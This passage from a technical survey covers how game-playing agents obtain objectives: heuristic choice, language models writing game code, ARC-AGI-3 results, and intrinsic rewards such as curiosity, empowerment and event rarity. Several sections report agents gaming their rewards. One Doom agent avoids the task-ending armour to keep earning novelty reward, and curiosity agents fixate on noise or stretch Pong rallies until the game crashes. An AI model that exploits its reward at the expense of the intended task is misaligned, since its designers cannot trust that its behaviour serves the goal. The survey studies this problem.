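CadiaPlayer used UCT to decide which moves deserved more of these simulated games. At each step, UCT picks the move with the highest value of

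average payoff + C√(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and C sets how much to explore. Suppose one move has averaged 0.6 over 80 simulations and another 0.5 over 20. With C at 0.5, the first comes to 0.72 and the second to 0.74, so UCT tries the second again. If it keeps doing worse, its bonus shrinks and UCT returns to the first.

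Unlike Fluxplayer's approach, simulation didn't depend on how the goal was worded. Its estimate of a position also improved with extra time, whereas a formula gives the same score however long the program runs. These advantages may explain the competition results, but the programs also differed in other ways.

Random games are a poor guide when winning takes a precise sequence of moves. Two random players seldom reach checkmate, and a trap that works on a random opponent may fail against a careful one. Schiffel and Thielscher had already argued that rule-based heuristics suit large games with few winning positions, and games with little preparation time, because a program would need many random games to learn anything useful. CadiaPlayer partly made up for the weakness of random games by recording which moves had done well across its simulations and choosing them more often in later ones,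 in effect learning a small heuristic during the match. AlphaZero later replaced the random games with a learned value function.

### Predicting which heuristic suits a game

Kuhlmann and colleagues had left open how to choose from a list of heuristics. Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues treated the choice as a prediction problem in *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* (2021). Ludii describes each game with named concepts such as "Dice", "Line" or "Sow". If similar heuristics work well in games with similar concepts, a program could choose a heuristic for a new game from its description alone.

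In one study, programs that looked two moves ahead played one another at 695 board games, each program using a different heuristic. The study used 13 simple heuristics, each in a version that maximises and a version that minimises.

| Heuristic | Average win rate | Games where it alone was best |
|---|---|---|
| Most pieces | 62.1% | 181 |
| Most legal moves | 57.8% | 65 |
| Pieces close to a corner | 57.3% | 44 |
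| Progress towards completing lines | 54.9% | 73 |
| Fewest pieces | 39.9% | 12 |

Counting pieces is the best single heuristic to try on an unknown game, but it outperformed every other heuristic in only about a quarter of games. Minimising the number of pieces usually works very badly, but it outperformed all others in 12 games.

The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict each heuristic's win rate from the concepts in a game's description. They tested it on each game after training it on the other 694. An agent that always counted pieces won 62.1 per cent of the time, and one that used the heuristic with the highest predicted win rate won 71.0 per cent. Choosing the best heuristic for every game would have won 78.7 per cent, so the model achieved a little over half of the possible improvement.

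The collection probably makes the task easier than it would be for a new kind of game. It contains 88 sowing games from the mancala family, for example, so a mancala game under test had 87 relatives in the training data. The programs also looked only two moves ahead, and a heuristic that helps a short search may matter less in a longer one.

The method narrows play style because it gives each game a single heuristic from a list that experts wrote, so every agent that uses it will favor the same style of play. A designer could also use the predictions to vary play style, by training one agent on each of several heuristics with similar predicted win rates.

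### Having a language model write the game as code

Most games' rules are written in ordinary language, not in GDL or Ludii. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate such rules into a working Python program. Their agent then used that program to search for good moves.

1. The agent plays five complete games at random and records them.
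2. Gemini receives the written rules and the recordings, and writes functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move, the end of the game and the reward.
3. Each recorded move becomes a test. If the code predicts a different position, reward or list of legal moves, Gemini gets the error and corrects the code, until every test passes or its budget of calls runs out.
4. Gemini can also write several value functions. Nobody has correct values to test them against, so they compete in a tournament and the agent keeps the winner.
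5. During play, the agent runs 1,000 simulations before each move. It judges new positions with the value function or with ten random games.

Card games also needed code to guess a sequence of hidden events, such as the deal, that fits what the player has seen so far.

The researchers tested ten games, including four they invented so that Gemini could not have seen them in training. In nine of the ten, the agent beat or matched Gemini choosing moves directly. In the five games without hidden information, the agent played about as well as the same search using the games' true code, so the translations were good enough to play with.

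Gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages, was too hard to translate accurately into code. After 500 calls to Gemini, the code still got more than a fifth of new test moves wrong. The agent outperformed Gemini at the game mainly because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move.

The value functions contributed less than the rules. The agent used a value function in only two games, a larger form of tic-tac-toe and a bargaining game. In the other games, value functions made play neither better nor worse. In the bargaining game, the value function clearly improved play, but only when the agent played in one of the two seats. With correct rules and 1,000 simulations per move, random games usually guided the agent well enough, at least in games of this size.

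The translation provides an objective but no intermediate rewards. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the approach to smaller models, the reward function in the generated code gives a reward only when the game ends. An agent trained in such a program would receive the same sparse reward as in the original game.

Passing the tests also does not guarantee that the code is good enough to play with. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) confirmed that the method beats direct play in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but found that a program that is accurate on random games is not necessarily fit for serious play. Random games can miss rare rules. If a rule comes up on average once in every 1,000 random moves, and the five recorded games contain 200 moves in total, the chance that the rule never appears is 0.999²⁰⁰,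 or about 82 per cent. If it never appears, code that omits it would pass every test, even though a strong opponent might use the rule in every game. If the missing rule concerns how a player wins, the agent will pursue the wrong goal even if its search works well.

### Games with no stated goal

ARC-AGI-3 gives the player no rules, score or stated goal, so there is no goal formula to turn into a heuristic.

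The benchmark's score for a level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the agent's, then squared. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed that level on their first try. ARC Prize Foundation gives later levels more weight, so the last level of a five-level game counts five times as much as the first. An agent gets little extra credit for beating the baseline and must stop after taking five times as many actions.

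The score combines whether an agent finds the goal with how quickly it reaches it. An agent that matches people on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 per cent. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent, although it evidently worked out the whole game. Very low scores are easier to interpret. An agent that needed five times as many actions as people on every level would still score 4 per cent, so one that scores below 1 per cent fails to complete most levels.

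### Scores during 2026

Frontier models were in that position when the benchmark launched in March. In *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reported scores of 100 per cent for people and 0.26 per cent for frontier AI. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Newer models that spring did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18 per cent in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

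Scores rose quickly from July. The Decoder reported a record of 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2 per cent on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize reported the September results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reported the latest results, which the organisers released on 4 December.

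| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A *harness* is the software that passes the screen to the model and the model's actions to the game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward nothing from earlier moves except the notes it chose to write. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that they fit in the model's context window.

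Memory accounts for much of the gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6's scores. With memory, GPT-6 Astra hardly needed extra thinking time. It scored 96.7 per cent with the provider's harness and no extended reasoning, compared with 35.2 per cent at the same setting with the standard harness. Human players keep their memories between moves, so the higher figures are a better guide to whether a model can work out an unstated goal, though the standard figures are better for comparing providers.

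With the provider's harness and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI models to need much more exploration than people, even in games they could finish.

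The price is still high for a general game player. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### How the models work out a game

GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. According to ARC Prize, the notes covered objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. One entry read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other entries listed which cell to click for each control, or a sequence of changes to make to a mechanism. Astra can use the notes as a small model of the game and plan without taking actions.

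When Astra could also run code, it turned such notes into programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a route-finder, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness around the same procedure. The model writes each game's mechanism as a program, tests the program against everything seen so far and uses it to plan. Lehrach and colleagues' method was similar, but here the model has no written rules to translate. In July the harness raised the combined score of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to about 99 per cent on the public games. The public games are easier than the private ones, and games with low scores got a second run with the stronger model.

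The objective is harder to trace than the mechanics. The examples that ARC Prize published from Astra's notes describe controls, positions and plans, but none includes a guess about what wins the level. A model can probably find out by playing the first level, which is deliberately easy. Some exploration will usually complete it, and the position at that moment is evidence about the goal. If the level ended when a block reached a matching outline, for example, the model can try the same thing on the next level and revise its guess if nothing happens.

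Hand-built strategies for these games have the same weakness as hand-written rewards. Researchers at Duke University designed a harness with a few public games in mind. ARC Prize Foundation reports that the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Tufa Labs, which won the first prize for open-source entries in June, had a small language model play by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team found that the model played worse with hand-crafted tools than when it was left to improvise. Tufa Labs also won the final competition, with 72.56 per cent.

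### What kind of goal the models can find

ARC Prize cautions that the results come from deterministic games with closed-ended mechanics and goals. In a deterministic game, one try is enough to learn what an action does in a given position, whereas a backgammon player may need hundreds of tries to tell a good move from a lucky roll. Players can also tell when they have met a closed-ended goal, because the level ends. A city-building game may never end, and players can reasonably disagree about what they are trying to build.

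The models also get some help from the standard instructions, which state that they are playing a game and that the goal is to win. The designers kept only games that at least two out of ten people could finish on their first attempt, using basic ideas such as objects, containment and symmetry. People therefore find the goals natural to guess, and this may also help language models because they have learned from a great deal of human writing. A game with an arbitrary goal would be a harder test.

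Within those limits, the models can now find an objective that nobody gave them. This objective is a condition for winning, which could serve as a sparse reward for training another agent. The reward would be the same however the agent won. The benchmark's score, however, counts actions, so an agent trained to maximise it would learn to take the shortest route and have no reason to explore the others.

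## Rewards for novelty, rare events and control

Because a winning condition gives only a sparse reward, researchers have looked for an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes for itself at every step with one formula for all games. Some formulas reward the agent for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. Others reward it for having control over what happens next, or for causing events that have been rare so far.

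### Curiosity as prediction error

A curiosity-driven agent trains a second network alongside its policy. This network, f, receives the current screen x and the chosen action a, and predicts what comes next. The reward is the size of its error:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here φ(x′) is a list of numbers that summarises the next screen, and the formula adds up the squared differences between the predicted and actual numbers. Each step also trains f, so an event yields less reward as it becomes familiar, and the agent has to go somewhere new to get more.

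Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two mazes and two simulated robot tasks. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, an agent that earns 1 point for every step it stays alive will get a high score.

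The choice of φ mattered. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the errors. Summaries from a network with fixed random weights did surprisingly well. So did summaries from a network trained to guess which action led from one screen to the next, a method that *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) had used in Super Mario Bros. The agents collected more game points than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games with the trained network and in 70 per cent with the random one.

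In Breakout, each brick the ball removes makes the remaining pattern less familiar, so the agent learned to keep hitting bricks. It also learned to stay alive, because losing the last life restores the original wall, which the agent can already predict. An agent trained on 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

Beating random play is a weak test, though, and in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agents did worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often works because game designers place new things along the route to success. If so, a curiosity reward still depends on a designer's judgement, much as the score does, and it should fail in games where progress looks repetitive.

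### When noise pays

Suppose square 1 of the corridor game has a lamp that comes on with probability 0.5 each time the player steps there. If φ is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every visit, however long the agent trains. The other squares soon give no reward, so the best policy is to move back and forth between squares 2 and 1 forever, as it was with the coin.

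Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a thought experiment about an agent that keeps watching a screen of static. Burda and colleagues tested it in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal. Agents with curiosity usually learned to reach the goal, and agents without it never did. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still eventually reached the goal.

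The problem also arises in real games. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, in a version that sometimes repeats the player's last action. Near a doorway, one repeated step determines which room the player enters, and no network can predict which room that will be. An agent rewarded for prediction errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Its average score was 400, even though it also received the game's own reward.

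Their alternative, random network distillation, changes what the agent predicts. A fixed network g with random weights converts each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list:

r = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖²

The same screen always gives the same g(x), so chance events in the game no longer make the answer unpredictable. The error is large mainly for screens unlike those the agent has already seen. Adding this error to the game's reward raised the average score to 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Without the game's reward, agents consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21.

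Another remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error instead of for the error itself. The lamp's error stays at 0.25, so the agent would get no reward from the lamp. Burda and colleagues thought such measures required too much computation for large-scale training. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to the idea and proposes monitoring learning progress to explore despite noise.

### How novelty-seeking agents play

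Curiosity rewards don't depend on an expert's opinion of good play, but they still favor some kinds of play over others. Once agents trained with random network distillation had collected the rewards they could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, slipping between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls". They suggest that because dangerous positions are hard to reach, these positions stay rare in the agent's experience and keep earning it a reward.

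In the 54-environment study, one curiosity-driven agent controlled both paddles in two-player Pong. Its rallies grew longer until they crashed the software running the game. A player must end rallies to win Pong, but this agent gained nothing by ending them.

Rewards for novelty can also discourage a winning plan, as the capture bonus discouraged the sacrifice. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. The exit lies behind two locked doors, so the player must leave two easier doors shut and save keys for the exit. Opening an easy door earns a reward immediately, long before saving a key brings any benefit. The agents seldom learned to save the keys.

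An agent rewarded for novelty may still settle on a single routine. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for reaching screens unlike any they had seen during the current attempt. Many learned one path to one highly rewarded moment, such as entering a new map. The researchers therefore trained agents in generations and gave later generations no reward for screens that earlier ones had already found. This produced a wider range of behaviour from the same starting point.

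Ashok and colleagues report that curiosity alone is not enough to complete these Game Boy games, which are much more complex than Atari games. They instead used curiosity as a search tool. Gemma-4-31B, a language model that can read images, studied the most rewarded stretches of play and wrote a guide to each game. It then used the guide to attempt 50 short tasks per game. Average success rose only from 40.7 to 41.5 per cent. Success rose from 72 to 88 per cent in Bomberman Pocket but fell by 29 per cent, relative to its earlier level, in the first Deja Vu game. Other methods did worse. When the model set its own practice tasks, for example, average success fell to 22.6 per cent.

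Designers usually add curiosity to the game's reward instead of replacing it:

total reward = game reward + β × intrinsic reward

According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people usually set the bonus weight β by hand and keep it fixed, although the right value may differ between tasks and stages of training. A novelty bonus is not potential-based in general, so a large β can change which policy is best, just as a large capture bonus can. With a small β of 0.01 and no tuning, curiosity still improved scores in four of five Atari games with sparse rewards.

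### Empowerment

*Empowerment* measures control. It is the most information an agent's actions can carry into its future states:

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

A is the next action or sequence of actions, S′ is the resulting state, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose A. In a game without chance, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in a fixed number of moves. If the effects of its actions are random, the agent has less control and the value falls.

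From squares 1, 2 and 3 of the corridor, one step can lead to two different squares, so empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. At both the pit and the exit, empowerment is 0 because the game is over and no action changes anything. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore avoid winning as much as losing, unless the game continued after a win.

*General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, applied the measure to two simplified games without telling the program the goal. Their version considers every sequence of n moves and then looks m moves further ahead, so that it favours positions that keep options open. It groups sequences that lead to similar futures and selects one from each group.

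The first game resembled Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a small space but can't pull them. A box blocked the only doorway, and the boxes had no target squares. With n at 4 and m at 3, the program could choose two of 256 possible sequences. In 95.3 per cent of the selections over 1,000 runs, it pushed the box to one side of the door or through it.

When the researchers raised m to 5, the program usually stopped just below the box without moving it, which kept the choice of side open. From there it could reach 38 different states (5.25 bits), compared with 31 (4.95 bits) after clearing the door. The look-ahead setting had therefore changed the style of play, even though the formula and the game were the same.

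A harder puzzle had three boxes, and a wrong push could trap any of them permanently. The program chose four plans of 14 moves each from 268 million possible sequences. Over 100 runs, its plans recovered the boxes as far as 14 moves allowed in 81, 43 and 69 per cent of cases.

The other game was a Pac-Man maze with three ghosts and no pills. The program had a model of how the ghosts moved but no instruction to survive. With m at 0, it made no real attempt to avoid them and soon died. With m at 1 or more, it fled, because being caught would leave it with no control. It also developed a habit of waiting for a ghost to enter the square directly behind it, where the ghost's next moves were easy to predict. Anthony and colleagues compare this to *kiting*, a tactic of luring enemies along.

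Empowerment resembles the board-game heuristic of having as many legal moves as possible, but it also accounts for whether the agent can predict their effects. In another test, the program stood between two rooms, one of which scrambled the controls in half of the runs. It entered the reliable room every time. The scrambling did not affect the choices of a program that only counted reachable squares.

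These are small demonstrations, and Anthony and colleagues judged the Sokoban results partly by whether they looked sensible to people. They argue that a measure without a goal can work because a game's rules often contain part of the goal. In Pac-Man, for example, the player must survive, and a dead player has no empowerment. Empowerment helps less when a player should give up options to win, as in an endgame where trading pieces leads to a simple victory. Calculating it also requires a model of the game, and the number of move sequences grows exponentially with the look-ahead.

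### More novelty is not always more knowledge

Intrinsic rewards can mislead even an agent that maximises them perfectly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this with a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, but doing so permanently switches off a display. If the agent doesn't inspect the machine, the display stays on and shows digits and random colours when the agent presses buttons, according to a rule the agent already knows.

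Inspecting is the better way to explore, because no finite wait can establish that the alarm will never ring. The agent loses no knowledge when the display goes dark, since it can generate typical display outputs from the known rule. Yet the display still produces reward when the agent has nothing left to learn from it, so the best policies skip the inspection under empowerment and under a reward for surprising observations. They also skip it under a reward for rarely seen observations if the agent plays for at least 64 steps.

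Better training can't fix this, since these are the best policies. Viteri and colleagues also prove that an undiscounted reward for the total information the agent gains about how the world works avoids the problem when there are finitely many possibilities. The agent then needs a probability for each possibility, which would be hard to supply for an unfamiliar video game.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared agents with people in Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft. Adults and children played for up to 20 minutes without a score or a stated goal. Each agent trained for a million steps with a reward for visiting varied states, a reward for new information, or a reward tailored to Crafter's achievements.

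Adults explored better than both kinds of intrinsically rewarded agents on all five measures. The agents with the tailored reward also beat the intrinsically rewarded agents on most measures. They matched the adults on the average share of achievements per game, which is close to what they were rewarded for. Expert knowledge of the game therefore still gave agents a clear advantage. The comparison with people is harder to interpret, because adults already know what trees and pickaxes are for.

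People who explored well visited more varied states and had more empowerment, but a simple measure of information gain did not correlate with their success. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept growing. Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding variety early and empowerment later. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that some intrinsic rewards could make up for one another's failures. Someone would still have to decide when to switch between rewards, or find a rule for doing so.

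### Paying more for rare events

Curiosity treats a flickering background and a captured flag alike if both are hard to predict. Justesen and Risi (2018), in *Automated Curriculum Learning by Rewarding Temporally Rare Events*, started instead from a list of events that people consider worthwhile, and let the formula set their values. Their method, Rarity of Events, pays this amount each time an event occurs:

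reward = 1 / max(τ, μ)

μ is the average number of times the event occurred per game over the last 100 games. The threshold τ, which they set to 0.01, limits the payment to 100. An event that occurs four times per game pays 0.25, and one that occurs once in 20 games pays 20. At its usual frequency, each event therefore earns about 1 point per game in total. As the agent gets better at something, that event pays less and harder ones become relatively more valuable.

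They tested the method in five scenarios based on the shooting game Doom, with a list of 26 events: moving one unit, shooting, picking up each type of item, killing any enemy, and killing one with each of ten weapon types. In each scenario, one agent learned from the scenario's own reward and another from rarity alone. The table shows average scores over 100 test games. The last five rows show how the agents trained on Deathmatch, an arena full of enemies, scored after the researchers removed all but one type of weapon.

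| Scenario | Trained on game reward | Trained on rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Health Gathering | 399 | **1,261** |
| Health Gathering Supreme | 305 | **1,427** |
| Deadly Corridor | 0 | **40** |
| My Way Home | 96.69 | **97.89** |
| Deathmatch | **4,611** | 4,062 |
| Chainsaw only | 1,025 | **3,750** |
| Chaingun only | 1,487 | **2,852** |
| Shotgun only | 1,375 | **1,832** |
| Plasma gun only | **4,538** | 3,248 |
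| Rocket launcher only | 616 | **1,463** |

The weapon tests showed a difference in play style. In ordinary Deathmatch, the two agents' scores did not differ significantly, but the agent trained on the game's reward had only one plan, which was to walk to the plasma gun (the strongest weapon) and shoot from cover. When the gun was missing, the agent still circled the spot where it had been. The agent trained on rarity had learned to use every weapon and adapted its tactics to the one available. It also lured enemies into side rooms, where rockets did the most damage.

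Rewarding variety worked against the task in My Way Home, where picking up a piece of armour completes the task and ends the game. After learning to do this reliably, the agent began to avoid the armour so that it could keep collecting rewards for moving around the maze. The published score comes from an earlier version of the agent, because Justesen and Risi tested whichever version had earned the highest game reward during training, although they did not use that reward to train it. They also trained only one agent per method and scenario, so the large differences might partly reflect luck in training.

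### A balanced version in Candy Crush

Very rare events cause a practical problem, because their payments can be many times larger than all the others and make training unstable. Lorenzo, Asadi and colleagues (2020), in *Use All Your Skills, Not Only The Most Popular Ones*, replaced the formula with one that depends on an event's share of all the events on the list:

reward = 1 − μ / Σμ

Suppose three events occur 4, 1 and 0.05 times per game, so that Σμ is 5.05.

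| Times per game | Rarity of Events | Balanced version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.99 |

The original formula rewards the rarest event 80 times as much as the most common one, while the balanced formula rewards it less than five times as much. The balanced formula also caps rewards at 1 and doesn't need τ.

The formulas also differ in how they reward general improvement. If an agent doubles the frequency of every event, the original formula eventually halves the reward for each occurrence, and the total per game returns to its previous level. The balanced rewards depend only on proportions, so they stay the same and the total doubles. However, the balanced formula no longer gives each event an equal total. At the frequencies above, the three events contribute about 0.83, 0.80 and 0.05 points per game.

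Lorenzo and colleagues, most of whom worked for the game's developer, King, tested both formulas in Candy Crush Friends Saga. In the game, players swap neighbouring candies to line up three or more of the same colour. Larger matches create six types of special candy with stronger effects. In the levels they used, the goal is to cover the board with jam within a limited number of moves. One group of agents earned rewards for spreading jam. The other two groups earned rewards only for creating special candies, one under the original formula and the other under the balanced one.

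For each reward, the researchers trained agents separately on three levels, with three trials per level and 80,000 games per trial. They then ran 10,000 test games on three other levels. For legal reasons, they published an altered win rate, so the figures below are an index showing only which agents won more. The creation rate is the chance that a move creates a special candy of a particular type, averaged over the types.

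| Test level | Measure | Jam reward | Rarity | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (easiest) | Win index | 9.43 | 5.19 | **10.64** |
| X (easiest) | Creation rate | 2.15% | 3.52% | **7.73%** |
| Y | Win index | 0.38 | 0.08 | **0.40** |
| Y | Creation rate | 1.79% | 2.73% | **5.74%** |
| Z | Win index | 0.01 | 0 | **0.02** |
| Z | Creation rate | 1.79% | 2.58% | **6.71%** |

Although their reward included nothing for spreading jam or winning, the balanced agents won about as often as the agents rewarded for spreading jam. Their lead on level X is small compared with the variation between trials (standard deviations of 2.22 and 0.99). But they played very differently. On level X, 43 per cent of the balanced agents' moves created a special candy, compared with 20 per cent for the jam agents.

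This is some of the clearest evidence that different rewards can produce agents with similar strength but different styles. The evidence is limited because style was measured by the same behaviour that was rewarded, and a general measure of play style might show a larger or smaller difference. The balanced agents were also still improving when training ended, whereas the jam agents had stopped improving within 10,000 games on the training level with published learning curves.

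Lorenzo and colleagues present their method as an alternative to earlier work on similar games, in which researchers hand-wrote strategies based on styles they recognised in human play. They criticise that approach for "introducing human bias and limiting the capabilities of agents". Yet they chose the six skills themselves, knowing that special candies help in almost every level, and King's level designers confirmed the connection. People therefore still decided that special candies were worth making, although the agent worked out how to make them. The tests covered only one of the game's five types of goal, and special candies may matter less for the others.

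### Who writes the list of events

A rarity formula is general, but it needs a list of events specific to each game. Bravi and Lucas (2020) make the same distinction in *Rinascimento* for Splendor, a board game about collecting tokens and cards. Their program logs an event whenever part of the game's state changes, which gave them 18 event types. They acknowledge that these events are specific to Splendor and that building the logging system takes time and engineering skill.

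Longer lists can support much more learning. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to obtain, on request, any of 107 Minecraft items, all still chosen by people. They added a bonus for collecting items other than the one requested, and withdrew it for items the agent could already get reliably. With this bonus and a scheme that concentrated practice on items whose success rates were changing, the agent learned to obtain 82 items at least 5 per cent of the time, compared with 17 for the simplest method.

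In a framework such as GVGAI, a program could generate the list of events automatically by treating each kind of collision between objects as an event. But the list would include collisions with enemies, so a reward for rare events would also reward the agent for dying in unusual ways. Justesen and Risi advise leaving out events that directly hurt performance and expect that designers may need some trial and error to find a good list.

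Splitting a behavior into more events also gives it more weight in the reward, even if nobody assigns weights explicitly. Under Rarity of Events, each event earns about 1 point per game, and 11 of the 26 events in Doom are for killing, while one is for movement. A designer who listed one event for killing and 11 for reaching different parts of the map would probably have trained an agent that explores more and fights less.

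## Searching for a reward function automatically

The designers of the Doom and Candy Crush agents chose their lists of events by hand and found out only after training whether the lists worked. A program can do this trial and error instead. It trains an agent on each of many candidate rewards, tests the agents and keeps the reward that produced the best agent.

### Two loops

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this search a precise form. In the inner loop, a new agent learns from a candidate reward R. In the outer loop, a separate *fitness measure* F scores everything the agent did during its life, and the search looks for the reward with the highest average score:

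R* = argmax_R E[F(h_R)]

Here h_R is the history of an agent that learned from R, and E averages over the games of interest and over chance. The agent never receives F. In a board game, F could be the number of wins, while R might be the number of captures or any other quantity a program can compute.

An agent that could instantly find the best policy for any reward would do best with the fitness measure itself as its reward. Real agents have limited practice, memory and computing power, so a different reward can lead to higher fitness.

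Suppose an agent playing the board game with two plans wins 10 per cent of its games until it learns a plan. If it trains only to win, it needs 100,000 games to learn the sacrificial plan, which wins 70 per cent of the time. With a capture bonus, it needs only 10,000 games to learn the material plan, which wins 60 per cent.

| Games in the agent's life | Total wins, win-only reward | Total wins, capture bonus |
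|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 80,000 | **115,000** |
| 550,000 | 325,000 | 325,000 |
| 1,000,000 | **640,000** | 595,000 |

If the agent's lifetime is shorter than 550,000 games, the search picks the capture bonus, even though it leads to the weaker plan. A search that counts wins during learning favours plans the agent can learn quickly, so a reward chosen automatically can still narrow play.

### Trying every reward on a grid

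Singh and colleagues tested the idea in Hungry Thirsty, the game that Booth and colleagues later gave to human experts. Fitness was the number of steps without hunger. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each with four values between −1 and 1, on agents that lived for 75,000 steps. The food and water stayed in place during each life but could be in different corners in the next. This reward did best:

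| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Drinking adds nothing to fitness, yet this reward gives a hungry agent 0.04 less per step when it is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward had a similar penalty for being thirsty while hungry, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some other rewards made agents drink so much that they ate too little.

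The plain reward, given only for steps without hunger, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect it gave agents too little reason to explore. Small negative rewards encourage exploration because initial value estimates near zero are then too high. The algorithms in Booth and colleagues' study could learn from a plain reward, so a reward's quality depends partly on the learner.

In a second game, the agent had to open a box and eat the food inside on the next step, before the food escaped. Singh and colleagues searched more than 54,000 reward functions. In one version of the game, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function reduced the penalty for hunger from −0.05 to −0.01 while one box was half-open, so agents practised opening boxes before there was anything to eat and could collect food as soon as it appeared. The search produced something like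 curiosity about boxes without a general formula for novelty.

### Evolving programs and signals

A grid of values soon becomes too large to search exhaustively. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) instead used genetic programming, which evolves small programs by altering and recombining the more successful ones. Each program took facts about the agent's situation and returned a reward.

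In Hungry Thirsty, programs that used only hunger and thirst beat the best reward from the grid, partly because they could use values between the grid's points. Programs that also used the agent's position did slightly better. Niekum also gave some programs two or four irrelevant random numbers as inputs, which slowed evolution relatively little. The method can therefore pick out useful inputs from a longer list, at least in a small game.

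Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) write in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* that searching for a reward function may be especially useful in varied environments, in changing environments, and when the agent's life is short. In a bibliography entry for the paper, W. Langdon notes that the improvement looks slight in an unchanging environment but larger when the environment changes or the agent has little time to learn.

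Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, applied a similar search to Pong, using three fitness measures at once: points scored, points lost and the length of rallies. They divided the screen into three regions and let the reward in each be 0 or 1, which gives eight possible rewards. After every million steps of training, they tested the agents and dropped the worst reward for each goal. These rewards survived:

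| Goal | Ball past opponent | Ball between paddles | Ball past agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score points | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep rallies going | 1 | 1 | 0 |

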